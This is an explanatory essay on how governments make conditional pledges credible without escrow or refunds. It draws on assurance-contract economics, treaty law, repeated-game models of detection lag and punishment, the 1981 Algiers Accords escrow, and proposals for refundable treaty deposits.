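# How states make conditional pledges credible without escrow or refunds

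## What an assurance contract does and which parts states lack

In an assurance contract, each party contributes on condition that enough others do, and gets its contribution back if they do not. Economists study these contracts as a way of paying for public goods such as dikes and lighthouses, which benefit everyone nearby whether or not they paid. Governments face a similar problem when they consider cutting emissions, limiting weapons or holding back the development of artificial intelligence, because each may be willing to act only if its rivals do too. A common answer is a conditional pledge, in which a state promises to act, or to do more, if named other states act. This resembles an assurance contract, but in most cases no third party holds what the states have promised or can give it back.

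### A worked example

Suppose ten coastal towns would each gain 150 from a shared sea wall. The wall costs 800, so it takes eight contributions of 100. If the towns pay the builder directly and only seven pay, the builder spends 700 on a wall that doesn't keep out water, and each of the seven loses 100.

An assurance contract puts a third party, say a bank, between the towns and the builder. The bank collects contributions until a deadline. If eight or more towns have paid, it passes the money to the builder; if only seven have, it sends each of them its 100 back. The table gives one town's gain or loss, after its own payment. (Assume that a ninth or tenth contribution buys nothing extra.)

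| How many of the other nine pay | Town stays out | Town pays, no refund | Town pays, with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Exactly seven | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Eight or nine | 150 | 50 | 50 |

With the bank in place, a town that contributes cannot end up worse off than it began, whatever the other nine do. Without the refund, paying beats staying out only if the town puts the chance that exactly seven others will pay above two thirds. With the refund, the town loses nothing when too few others pay, so it can ignore those cases. It should then pay as long as it thinks it is more than twice as likely to be the decisive eighth contributor as to be an unneeded ninth or tenth.

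The bottom row shows a problem that the refund does not solve. A town that expects eight others to pay gets 150 by staying out and only 50 by paying, so it has a reason to free ride. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) distinguishes this incentive from the fear of wasted effort, using the example of a town that must raise a dike to six feet before the river floods. A resident who works on the dike alone loses 100. If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people turn up, that loss falls to zero, but the resident still does better by leaving the job to the others (950 against 900). If work will start only when everyone turns up, free riding disappears too, because any single absence stops the project.

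But when the dike needs every resident's signature, one refusal leaves the town to flood, and a resident who expects a refusal has no reason to sign. For a town of 25, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no one would gain by changing only their own choice, and only one of them produces a dike. His remedy is the "dominant" assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. When the project needs every signature, signing then leaves a resident better off than refusing, whatever the others do. Tabarrok's model assumes that the entrepreneur's promise to pay the bonus is enforceable, as a lottery's promise to pay prizes is.

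Laboratory evidence on how much refunds matter is mixed. *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds* (Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf, 2009) found that a full refund clearly raised efficiency when people contributed at the same time. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly, and almost all of its groups reached the threshold. One likely reason for the difference is that contributions in the 2025 game earned something even below the threshold. Emission cuts by seven countries likewise do some good even if an eighth never joins, whereas restraint in an arms race may achieve nothing if too few states take part. The 2009 study also found that, under the same refund rule, groups did better when members contributed one after another than all at once. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that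 seeing others contribute first can partly substitute for a refund.

### Five functions and who performs them

An assurance contract has five functions: stating the condition, holding the stake, testing whether the condition has been met, releasing the stake to the project if it has, and refunding it to the contributors if it has not.

In private life, a fundraising platform performs most of these functions, with a bank or payment company handling the money. *Assurance Contracts* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes one such platform, Fundable. It held contributions in escrow as a third party, releasing them only if a group reached its goal and otherwise returning them in full. The British site Crowdfunder has a similar "All or Nothing" option. Under this option, contributors get their money back within 5 to 10 working days of a failed campaign, according to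 Crowdfunder's *What happens if the project I pledge on doesn't reach their target*.

Kickstarter doesn't hold backers' money during a campaign. It charges them only at the deadline, and only if the project has met its goal. A platform can do this because it can charge people who signed up earlier without negotiating with them again. But once the project's creator has spent the money, a refund may not be possible, according to Kickstarter's *A project I backed isn't able to fulfill*.

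A contributor can sue a platform that keeps money it should have returned, and the court doesn't need the platform's permission to hear the case or to seize its assets.

### What states have in place of the court

No comparable court sits above governments. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the default rules for treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, even if the members need that state's participation.

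A state that does join must still agree separately to face a judge. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative or hear one unless the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, according to its publication *The Court at a glance*. They can accept it for a single dispute, through a clause in a treaty (more than 300 treaties have one), or through a standing declaration. In July 2024, the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed declarations by 74 of the 193 member states. States may exclude whole categories of dispute from these declarations. The Court's judgments bind the parties, but it has no officers to enforce them. If a state defies a judgment, the Charter allows the other side to turn to the Security Council,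 where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

States can often leave, too, and many treaties contain an exit clause. Where a treaty has none, the United Nations convention on the law of treaties bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one party can also free the others, within limits. Lawful exit matters as much as cheating for a conditional pledge, because it leaves the states that restrained themselves on the departing government's account just as exposed.

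### How the five functions fare between states

Of the functions of an assurance contract, states are best at stating the condition. Negotiators choose how a treaty enters into force, so they can write a threshold into the text, for example that no obligations apply until eight named countries have ratified. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties had a threshold too. A conference adopted it in May 1969, but it took effect only in January 1980, after enough states had joined.

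Deciding what the condition should require of each country is harder. In the sea-wall example every contribution is 100, but governments face different costs, and each knows its own better than anyone else's. *Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments* (2021) models an agreement in which each country gains by exaggerating its hardship, because countries in difficulty get lighter quotas. If an international body wants every country to join but cannot investigate these claims, the best it can do in the model is set the same quota for all. If staying out also carries no penalty, that quota falls to what the least willing country would have done without an agreement. Investigation helps because it lets the body punish false claims as well as refusal to join. The model assumes that emissions are perfectly visible, so it understates the testing problem.

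Testing involves counting pledges and checking conduct, and states have a ready-made institution only for the counting. A depositary, which may be a government or an international organisation, keeps the treaty, must act impartially, and tells everyone when the required number of ratifications has arrived, as a platform does with pledges. But a ratification only promises performance, whereas a payment into the bank is itself performance, so states' conduct still has to be checked, and nobody does this unless the states set up a system for it.

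States rarely have a third party hold what they pledge. Missiles, power stations and data centres stay on the territory and under the control of the government that made the pledge. The nearest legal equivalent is a signatory's duty, before a treaty takes effect, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But the signatory still keeps what it pledged, and it can end the duty by making clear that it no longer intends to join. Some governments have put money into deposits and escrow accounts with third parties, but these are exceptions.

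The analogy is weakest at the release of funds. When the eighth town pays, the bank transfers the money without needing anyone's further agreement, but when the eighth country ratifies, no transfer follows automatically. The treaty now obliges its parties to perform in good faith, yet each government must still decide to do so every year that the treaty lasts. Members of a conditional pledge therefore need assurance both that enough states will join and that those who join will do what they promised. The private contract provides both together, while an entry threshold provides only the first. The threshold also may not protect members if others later leave. Under the United Nations convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If a pact needed eight members and three have left, it by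 default still binds the other five.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, ending a treaty frees its parties from performing it further but does not give them a refund. The rights, obligations and legal situations already created by performing the treaty remain. The convention comes closest to a refund when a treaty was void from the start. Each party may then ask the others to restore, "as far as possible", the position that would have existed without the treaty.

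### Why restraint cannot be refunded

Better courts would not fully close this last gap, because much of the difficulty lies in what states contribute. Suppose the ten towns are ten countries, and each contribution is a year of not building something, which costs the country 100. Seven countries hold back for the year, then learn that the eighth never did. Each of the seven has lost 100, as in the table's "no refund" column, and there is no pot of 700 to hand back, because the 700 was lost through factories that did not run and machines that nobody built.

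Money can be refunded after it is contributed and before it is spent, but restraint has no such interval because a country uses up its contribution in the act of making it. A treaty's entry threshold works roughly like Kickstarter, where people sign up now and pay only once enough others have signed. The threshold protects a state until the treaty starts, but from the first day of performance the state can't recover what it gives up.

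A state that stops restraining itself recovers the freedom to act from then on, so it can build next year what it left unbuilt this year. Its loss in the meantime depends on two things. The first is the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and the moment the other side can respond to it. If restraint costs a faithful state 100 a year, it loses 200 with a two-year lag and 50 with a six-month lag. The second is the cheater's lasting gain, the part of its advantage that remains after the others have caught it and cooperation has ended. A country that used the lag to burn cheap coal keeps the profits. One that used it to build a weapon or a technology its rivals lack may keep a lead that no later effort closes, in which case the faithful state loses far more than the output it gave up.

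Money could in principle make up for a lost year, but someone would have to agree to pay it, and someone would again have to enforce that promise.

### The substitutes

Governments have developed devices that each replace some missing part of an assurance contract. None of these devices creates an enforcer that a state cannot refuse, so they depend on states having more to gain from keeping a promise than from breaking it.

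| Device | What it involves | Function it tries to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional targets | A state announces one target and a stricter one that applies if others match it | Stating the condition |
| Conditional laws | A legislature ties its own country's commitment to what a rival does | Stating the condition, and keeping the government to it |
| Deposits and escrow accounts | A third party holds money or property for the states | Holding the stake |
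| Verification | Inspectors, satellites or instruments check conduct | Testing the condition after the treaty starts |
| Release clauses, including snapback (the return of earlier sanctions unless there is a decision to keep them lifted) | A state may stop performing when others fail to perform | Refunding, for the future only |
| Phased steps and graduated reciprocation | Each side makes a small concession and continues only if the other answers in kind | Holding and refunding, by keeping small the stake that a state cannot recover |
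| Penalties | A party that misses its commitment bears an agreed cost | The court behind the contract |
| Results-based payments | A payer transfers money only after someone has measured and verified the result | Testing before release |

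## When a conditional promise between states holds without an enforcer

A conditional promise that no court enforces lasts only while each state does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists study this comparison with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice period after period. In the simplest version, two states each choose whether to restrain themselves.

### The two-state model

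In each period, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. While both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of R. If one cheats while the other holds back, the cheater gets T and the other gets S. Once restraint has collapsed on both sides, each gets P. Because T > R > P > S, a state does better in any single period by not restraining itself, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to collapse.

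States usually value later payoffs less than immediate ones. A payoff one period away is worth d times the same payoff today, where d, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A payoff two periods away is worth d^2 times as much as it would be today, and so on. A low d can reflect impatience or doubt that the relationship will last.

Suppose both states follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: restrain yourself until you find that the other has cheated, then stop for good. Neither can react until L periods after the cheating starts, so L is the detection lag. A state that keeps its promise gets R forever, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A state that cheats gets T for L periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

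R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L,

which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

On the right, T − R is what a cheater gains per period before the other side responds, and T − P is how far its payoff drops when the response comes. On the left, d^L is the weight a state puts today on a drop that starts L periods from now, which shrinks as the lag gets longer.

If R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint holds with a lag of six periods but not seven. The longest lag at which it holds is 13 periods when d = 0.95 and three when d = 0.8.

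Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for a continuous-time model. He points out that if states could detect and answer cheating instantly, nobody would gain by cheating and there would be no enforcement problem. The condition must hold for each state separately, which makes unequal deals fragile. If two states split their joint payoff of 6 into 3.5 and 2.5, the state receiving 2.5 will keep its promise only if cheating is answered within four periods.

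Patience helps states keep an agreement, but it can also make them take longer to reach one. When states care about the distant future, better terms are worth more to them and they lose less by holding out for them. In Fearon's model, if the states don't settle at once, halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay.

The condition leaves out the victim's payoff, S, because it doesn't affect whether the rival gains by cheating. But S does determine how much a state loses if it trusts a rival whose temptation or patience it has misjudged. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee restraint, because if each state expects the other to cheat from the start, neither has a reason to hold back, however patient they are.

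### Gains that outlast detection

So far, the cheater's advantage has ended when the other side responded. Now let the cheater keep a lasting gain of g per period, so that after detection it gets P + g instead of P. The condition becomes

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − g).

With g = 1.5, the required value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Since 0.9^2 is 0.81 and 0.9^3 is about 0.73, the tolerable lag falls from six periods to two. With g above 2, a state caught cheating still gets more than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise, so verification can't deter cheating, however fast it is. The table gives the total value of cheating when d = 0.9, compared with 30 in every case for keeping the promise.

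| Detection lag (periods) | No lasting gain | g = 1.5 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 29.8 | 37.9 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

These figures treat g as the same however short the lag. In practice a cheater probably keeps more the longer it goes unnoticed, in which case quick detection helps twice, by bringing the loss forward and by keeping the lasting gain small. Verification is of no use only against a gain that a state can secure almost at once. (States can also reduce what a cheater can take in one go by dividing a concession into steps.)

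### Why states may not carry out the threat

The inequality does not account for a weakness in the grim trigger. When restraint collapses, the punisher's payoff falls from 3 to 1 along with the cheater's, so both would soon do better to forgive and start again. A cheater that foresees this expects 5 until it is detected and 3 afterwards, which is better than 3 throughout, whatever the detection lag or discount factor.

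Under a grim trigger, countries stop cooperating permanently once anyone cheats. In an example from an analysis of environmental agreements for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, this threat can sustain full cooperation among any number of countries as long as the discount factor is at least one half. But if the countries can renegotiate after someone cheats, full cooperation may fail even when they barely discount the future.

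A punishment can survive renegotiation only if the punisher gains more from carrying it out than from forgiving. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows that such a punishment always exists for two states that are patient enough. Under a strategy called Getting-Even, a state that has cheated for 20 periods must then restrain itself for 20 periods while the other does not. The injured state has no reason to end the repayment early, because it benefits from the cheater's restraint without having to restrain itself. The cheater accepts because repayment leads back to cooperation.

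This punishment is more credible than permanent collapse, but also milder. If S is 0 in the running example, a state gains 2 in each period it cheats and loses 3 when it repays L periods later. Restraint holds if 3·d^L is at least 2, so the lag can be at most three periods instead of six.

### More states

With many states, punishing one cheater means giving up a great deal of cooperation among the rest. In a simple case of Barrett's model, each country that restrains itself pays a cost c and gives a benefit b to every country, itself included. Suppose one of N countries has cheated and is now making amends. If the others withhold their restraint, as the punishment requires, each gets only b, from the former cheater's restraint. If they forgive it and all N restrain themselves, each gets bN − c. They will therefore go through with the punishment only if b ≥ bN − c, or

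N ≤ 1 + c/b.

In Barrett's model, each country that cooperates gives up c and provides a benefit of b to every country, including itself. With b = 3 and c = 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. Five countries would each gain 11 from it, but because they would gain so much, four of them would rather forgive the fifth for defecting than punish it. With b = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gives up 149 for a net gain of 1. Barrett concludes that agreements among all the world's countries can hold without an enforcer only when there is little to gain from them.

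The FAO analysis's simulations of rich countries paying to conserve biological diversity follow the same pattern. At most three countries could sustain cooperation when full cooperation among 20 countries would have added 182 to their total net benefits, whereas 23 could when full cooperation would have added 0.2.

Both analyses treat countries as identical, and neither rules out partial cooperation. In another model in the same paper, Barrett assumes that countries always honour what they sign but are free not to sign. With five countries, b = 3 and c = 4, two sign and three stay out. The signatories get 2 each and the free riders get 6 each.

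Negotiators can also keep more members by asking less of each. In an example in Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), a country that breaks a climate agreement saves the cost of its own contribution for one period and then loses everyone's cooperation. Countries with a discount factor of at least 0.5 will make the contribution that is best for the group. Countries with a discount factor of 0.4 will contribute at most 80% of that amount. Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) makes a related argument about the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which countries chose their own targets for cutting emissions. Modest pledges are less tempting to break and make joining cheaper.

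In Harstad's 2024 example, a larger group makes compliance easier, because each member has more to lose if cooperation ends. This seems to contradict Barrett, but the example relies on the threat of a permanent return to business as usual, which Barrett expects states to renegotiate.

The two also disagree about whether it is harder to get countries to join or to comply. Barrett argues that a threat that deters a country from staying out will also deter it from cheating, since the worst a member can do is behave like a non-member. Harstad considers compliance arguably harder. When a country openly stays out, the others contribute less, but a member that cheats in secret benefits from their full contributions until they notice. Much of this disagreement comes from the delay in detection. The countries in Barrett's model hardly discount the future, so a delayed response deters them almost as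 well as a prompt one. Harstad's argument applies better where cheating takes a long time to detect and governments are impatient.

States appear to keep most of the treaties they sign, but this is weak evidence that they would keep a more demanding one without an enforcer. Barrett describes a dispute over why compliance is high. Chayes and Chayes credit a norm of compliance, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that states mostly avoid demanding treaties. Fearon's model gives some support to the reply, because states that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it. The negotiations on record are therefore mostly about deals that states thought could be enforced.

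### Uncertain detection

The basic model assumes that the other side always discovers cheating, though after a delay. Harstad extends his example to cases where others detect cheating only with probability q, and to punishments that end after a fixed time. In the running example, with a lag of one period, cheating once gains a state 2. If cooperation collapses permanently after detection, a q of 11% is enough to deter cheating. If the states resume cooperation after three periods, q must be at least 41%. If they resume after one period, even certain detection is not enough. Inspectors therefore need to detect a much larger share of violations when punishments are short.

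Evidence may also arrive after an unpredictable delay. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show that cooperation can still last if the players are patient enough. For example, if all evidence arrives within five periods, the players can split their relationship into six separate games and play them in rotation. By the time they return to a game, everyone knows what happened in it last time. The delay has the same effect as lowering the discount factor, in this case from 0.9 to 0.9^6. Under further assumptions, the result extends to evidence that may never arrive. The players then wait to react until everyone has probably seen the evidence, which makes mistaken responses rarer but lengthens the lag.

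An unclear signal can mistakenly set off a damaging punishment. Harstad's work on imperfect monitoring suggests that countries can reduce this danger by investing more in green technology than they otherwise would. A country with plenty of wind power gains less by breaking a limit on emissions, so a shorter punishment is enough to deter it. But in some cases in his 2024 paper, the same investment weakens enforcement, because a country that no longer wants to burn coal can't credibly threaten to do so in response to another country's violation.

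### Four questions for any device

Four questions follow for any device that states use in place of an enforcer:

1. Can the other side observe whether a state is meeting the condition?
2. How long is the detection lag?
3. How much of a cheater's gain lasts?
4. Will the other states carry out their response?

How easily others can observe a violation depends partly on what the agreement bans. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, contrasts a ban on nuclear tests, where the difference between testing and not testing is fairly clear, with limits on biological weapons, which permit defensive but not offensive work. An inspector might see everything in a biological laboratory and still not know whether its government had broken the rules.

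The lag includes the time it takes to confirm a violation, persuade allies and act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered an arms control treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A War on the Rocks article on AI agreements raises a similar question, whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. Persuasion can take longer than detection, or fail. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but could not convince many of its allies. He adds that some governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

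The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposes asking whether timely remedies could reverse the damage from a violation. This test is stricter than asking whether a state could respond in time, because the cheater may keep much of what it gained even after a prompt response.

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating. He distinguished responses that only restore the military situation that would have existed without the treaty from those that go further. According to Roberts, Iklé thought restoration alone would deter little, because a cheater could expect to end up no worse off than if there had been no treaty.

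The two-state model shows when he is right. Going back to P is a real loss for a state that valued the agreement, but not for one that joined with little interest in it. If R were 1.2 instead of 3, the required value of d^L would be 0.95, and even a lag of one period would be too long. Deterring such a state takes a punishment worse than P. Iklé warned that the injured country would have to make a "double sacrifice" to impose it, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

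Most members of a large treaty may have little reason to make sacrifices to enforce it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. He argues that states may not form a coalition to enforce the treaty when a violation doesn't endanger them.

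## Deposits and escrow accounts between states

States have used escrow to settle at least one major crisis. In January 1981, Iran freed 52 Americans it had held since militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, in exchange for billions of dollars that a neutral bank was holding. Scholars have since proposed that states similarly back treaties with deposits they would lose if they broke their commitments.

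### The Algiers Accords

The United States froze Iranian government property on 14 November 1979, ten days after the embassy seizure. By January 1981, the two governments were negotiating through Algeria, and a central issue was how Iran could be sure of getting its money. Tehran radio complained that Washington was offering only the president's signature as a guarantee and said Iran would accept neither Carter's nor Reagan's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981). That chronology was compiled from unverified public reports.

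The settlement of 19 January took the form of a declaration by Algeria, to which Iran and the United States each formally agreed. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the undertakings attached to it set out the exchange in four steps:

1. The United States would move Iranian gold, securities and bank deposits into escrow at a central bank acceptable to both sides, in the name of Algeria's central bank. They chose the Bank of England.
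2. Once the account held $7.955 billion, including about 1.6 million ounces of gold, Algeria's central bank would notify both governments, and Iran would have to let the hostages leave immediately.
3. The Algerian government would certify that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank would then instruct the Bank of England to pay out.

Until Algeria certified the departure, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice. The assets went back to the United States if Iran cancelled, or if the United States cancelled and the hostages were still in Iran when the notice ran out. If the hostages left after the United States gave notice but before it ran out, Iran's side was still entitled to the payout. Iran could therefore get the money only by letting the hostages leave, and the United States couldn't take it back once they had left.

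The transfer took place on 20 January. According to ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), an account based on a State Department lawyer's recollections, the codes for the telex messages between banks did not work properly, and President Carter had to intervene personally during the night. Iran then kept the hostages' plane on the ground until Ronald Reagan took office at noon.

Iran directly received about $2.87 billion of the $7.955 billion. The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans from groups of banks that included American banks. Another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other debts and disputed interest.

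### The security account

The Accords also created a fund to back a longer-term promise. Iran and the United States agreed to set up a tribunal in The Hague to hear, among other things, claims against Iran by American citizens and companies. As further Iranian assets came out of banks in the United States, half would go to Iran and half into a security account, until the account held $1 billion. If the balance later fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up. Under an agreement published by the Dutch government (1981), the central bank of the Netherlands took on managing the bank that held the account.

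An American who won a case at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal could collect from an account that Iran no longer controlled. Iran had accepted the tribunal's authority in advance, so it could not block a ruling by refusing to take part. Each government appointed three of the nine members, and those six chose the other three. But the account secured awards only up to its balance. Beyond that, claimants had to rely on Iran's promise to refill it.

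Iran spent more than four years recovering surplus funds because they had passed from the neutral bank to the United States' own central bank. The $3.667 billion sent to New York was more than the loans required, and in October 1982 Iran filed a claim for the surplus. The United States argued that no operative provision of the Accords obliged it to hand the money over, and that the two governments should negotiate. By March 1986 the balance, with interest, had reached $485 million, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986). The tribunal held that the United States could not keep Iranian funds that the agreed purposes did not require. In May 1987 the United States returned $454 million, according to a report by Iran's official news agency carried in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

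### What made the exchange possible

The United States already controlled the money, and money is easy to divide. The money belonged to Iran, so Washington gave up leverage rather than its own wealth. Even so, Carter needed unusual legal powers to deliver it, because American claimants had obtained court orders against Iranian assets and some banks had used Iranian deposits to cover Iran's debts to them. In *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages* (1981), Carter told Congress that he had used emergency legislation to cancel the claimants' rights over the assets and order the banks to reverse their deductions.

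Iran put the former Shah's fortune at $10 billion, and one Iranian member of parliament wanted all of it in escrow before any hostage left. But an Iranian newspaper called the demand for its return unrealistic, because most of the money had already left the United States. Iran settled for information about the assets of the Shah's estate and close relatives, some legal help in pursuing those assets, and a freeze on any of their property in the United States that became the subject of a lawsuit there.

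Both sides also accepted the intermediaries. The Bank of England held the assets, but the Algerian government decided whether the condition had been met. Time magazine suggested that Iran would probably trust the bank because the bank had loudly protested against the freeze.

The condition was unusually simple. Algeria could see whether the hostages had left, the departure could be completed in a day, and Iran could not easily reverse it. The United States also pledged not to interfere in Iran's internal affairs "from now on". That pledge can never be completed, and the escrow account did not secure it. Limits on weapons or emissions are more like this pledge than like the hostages' departure.

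### Deposits that states lose by breaking a treaty

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a way to secure promises to contribute to a public good. Each state first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any state refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and no state is bound to contribute. If every state pays, each then decides whether to make its agreed contribution. States that contribute in full get their deposits back, and the others lose theirs.

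Suppose the contribution is a cut in emissions. Let a be what each tonne of cuts costs the state making it, b what that tonne is worth to the same state, and x its agreed cut. By not cutting, the state saves ax and loses bx, so the deposit D deters it if

D > (a − b)x.

In a simple example, ten countries each promise to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes. Each tonne costs $50 to cut and is worth $10 to every country, including the one that cuts it. A country that breaks its promise saves $5 billion and loses $1 billion in benefits, so the deposit must be more than $4 billion to deter this. The table shows one country's net gain in billions of dollars with a deposit of $4.5 billion.

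| What the country does | All nine others cut | No other country cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts, and gets any deposit back | 5 | −4 |
| Does not cut, with no deposit at stake | 9 | 0 |
| Does not cut, and loses its deposit | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The deposit changes a country's best choice from not cutting emissions to cutting them, whatever the others do. Taking a cheater's deposit also doesn't hurt the other members, so they have less reason to forgive the cheater than the countries in Barrett's model do.

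In *The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (2016), the legal scholar Druzin proposes a permanent Commons Management Fund, possibly under the United Nations. States would register a treaty with the fund and pay deposits, which they would get back with interest when the treaty ended. The fund would investigate alleged breaches, deducting part of the deposit for minor ones and possibly keeping all of it for major ones. It could set each deposit as a percentage of national income to avoid excluding poorer countries.

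Druzin sees the deposit mainly as a way for states to show that they mean to comply. He assumes that states sign environmental treaties in good faith and break them because they fear others will. If so, even a modest deposit might reassure them enough to keep a treaty from collapsing. But in the ten-country example, a country gains by cheating even when it is certain the other nine will cut, so reassurance alone would not be enough.

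### Getting every state to pay in

Gerber and Wichardt argue that even a state tempted to cheat has a reason to pay a deposit, because it gains by binding itself if this also binds everyone else. In the example, a country gets $5 billion if all ten pay their deposits and nothing if the plan fails. They compare the deposit to a smoker's public announcement that he is quitting, which gives him more to lose if he fails.

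This reply depends on the others giving up if one country refuses. But if nine countries went ahead without the tenth, each would still gain $4 billion, and the tenth would gain $9 billion without paying. Even if only six went ahead, each would gain $1 billion. A country that expects the rest to go ahead therefore has good reason to stay out.

Laboratory experiments point to the same weakness. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing how much to contribute. If too few joined, everyone got their deposit back and contributions were voluntary. Otherwise, members got their deposits back if they complied. Groups achieved almost the best possible result when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. When only some had to join,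 deposits worked far less well and sometimes made results worse.

The rule that everyone must join may explain part of this success. McEvoy (2008) found that it also raised contributions in an experiment without deposits. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, another laboratory study, suggests that punishing people who break an agreement does little to improve compliance unless something also discourages people from staying out.

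Druzin argues that a state's reluctance to pay would at least reveal its lack of commitment. That would be a useful warning to other states before they gave anything up, but it wouldn't get the reluctant state to join.

Administrative fees create a further difficulty, because a country that pays its deposit while another refuses loses the small share that the institution keeps. With such a fee, Gerber and Wichardt's model has two stable outcomes, one in which every country pays and one in which none does. In the example, a 1% fee would put $45 million at risk for a country that stands to gain $5 billion. That risk is comparatively small, but it is still a reason not to pay if the country expects another to refuse.

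### How large the deposit must be

The $4 billion minimum applies only if a country that cheats always loses its deposit. If the chance of losing it is one in two, the deposit must be more than $8 billion.

Each country must also be able to afford the deposit and the cut at the same time. Here that means more than $9 billion: at least $4 billion for the deposit and $5 billion for the cut. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing large projects into steps and reusing the deposit for each step. If each country cut 50 million tonnes a year for two years, a deposit of just over $2 billion would be enough. Druzin suggests starting with small deposits and raising them over time.

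Smaller steps help only if the gain from cheating also comes in small pieces. In the two-state model of the previous section, even instant detection could not deter a state that would gain a lasting 2.5 per period by cheating, but a deposit can. Suppose the deposit earns interest at the state's discount rate, and the fund keeps both deposit and interest if the state cheats. When d = 0.9 and the detection lag is one period, cheating is worth 36.5 and keeping the promise is worth 30, so the deposit must exceed 6.5. With a lag of six periods, it must exceed 12, four times what mutual restraint is worth to the state each period. If a state thought that a secret weapon would give it decisive power over its rivals, perhaps no deposit it could afford would deter it.

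In a later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that deposits could raise contributions even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable, and when participants were unsure how much they would benefit from the public good. This supports Druzin's view that deposits help states coordinate. But the organisers of an experiment can hold the money and see what everyone contributes, which is much harder to arrange between governments.

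### Holding the fund and ruling on forfeiture

Gerber and Wichardt suggest that an independent institution such as the World Bank could hold the deposits. It would only have to refuse to return money, which they consider far easier than collecting fines from states afterwards. However, any bank operates under some government's laws, and that government may be a party to the treaty or an ally of one. In 1979, for example, the United States froze Iran's deposits, even those at foreign branches of US banks. States might also try to recover their deposits by leaving the treaty, so the rules would have to specify whether withdrawal counts as a breach.

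Someone must also decide whether a state has complied. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, notes that a penalty must be large enough to deter cheating and that states must expect it to be imposed. The second requirement also limits what a deposit can signal, because a refundable deposit costs an honest state little and discourages a dishonest one only if that state expects to lose it.

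Druzin would leave the investigation to the fund. In one version of his plan, the fund would give forfeited deposits to other members to encourage them to watch for breaches, though this would also give them a reason to make false accusations. Gerber and Wichardt would instead require each state to prove that it had contributed, so the institution would need to do little monitoring. That could work for a promise to build a wind farm, but a government would find it much harder to prove that it had no secret weapons laboratory, because inspectors could search every declared site and still miss an undeclared one.

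## Conditional emission targets at Copenhagen and the problem of comparable effort

Governments announced emission targets around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 without depositing anything to back them. Several offered to cut more if others did too, and they would judge for themselves whether the others had done enough.

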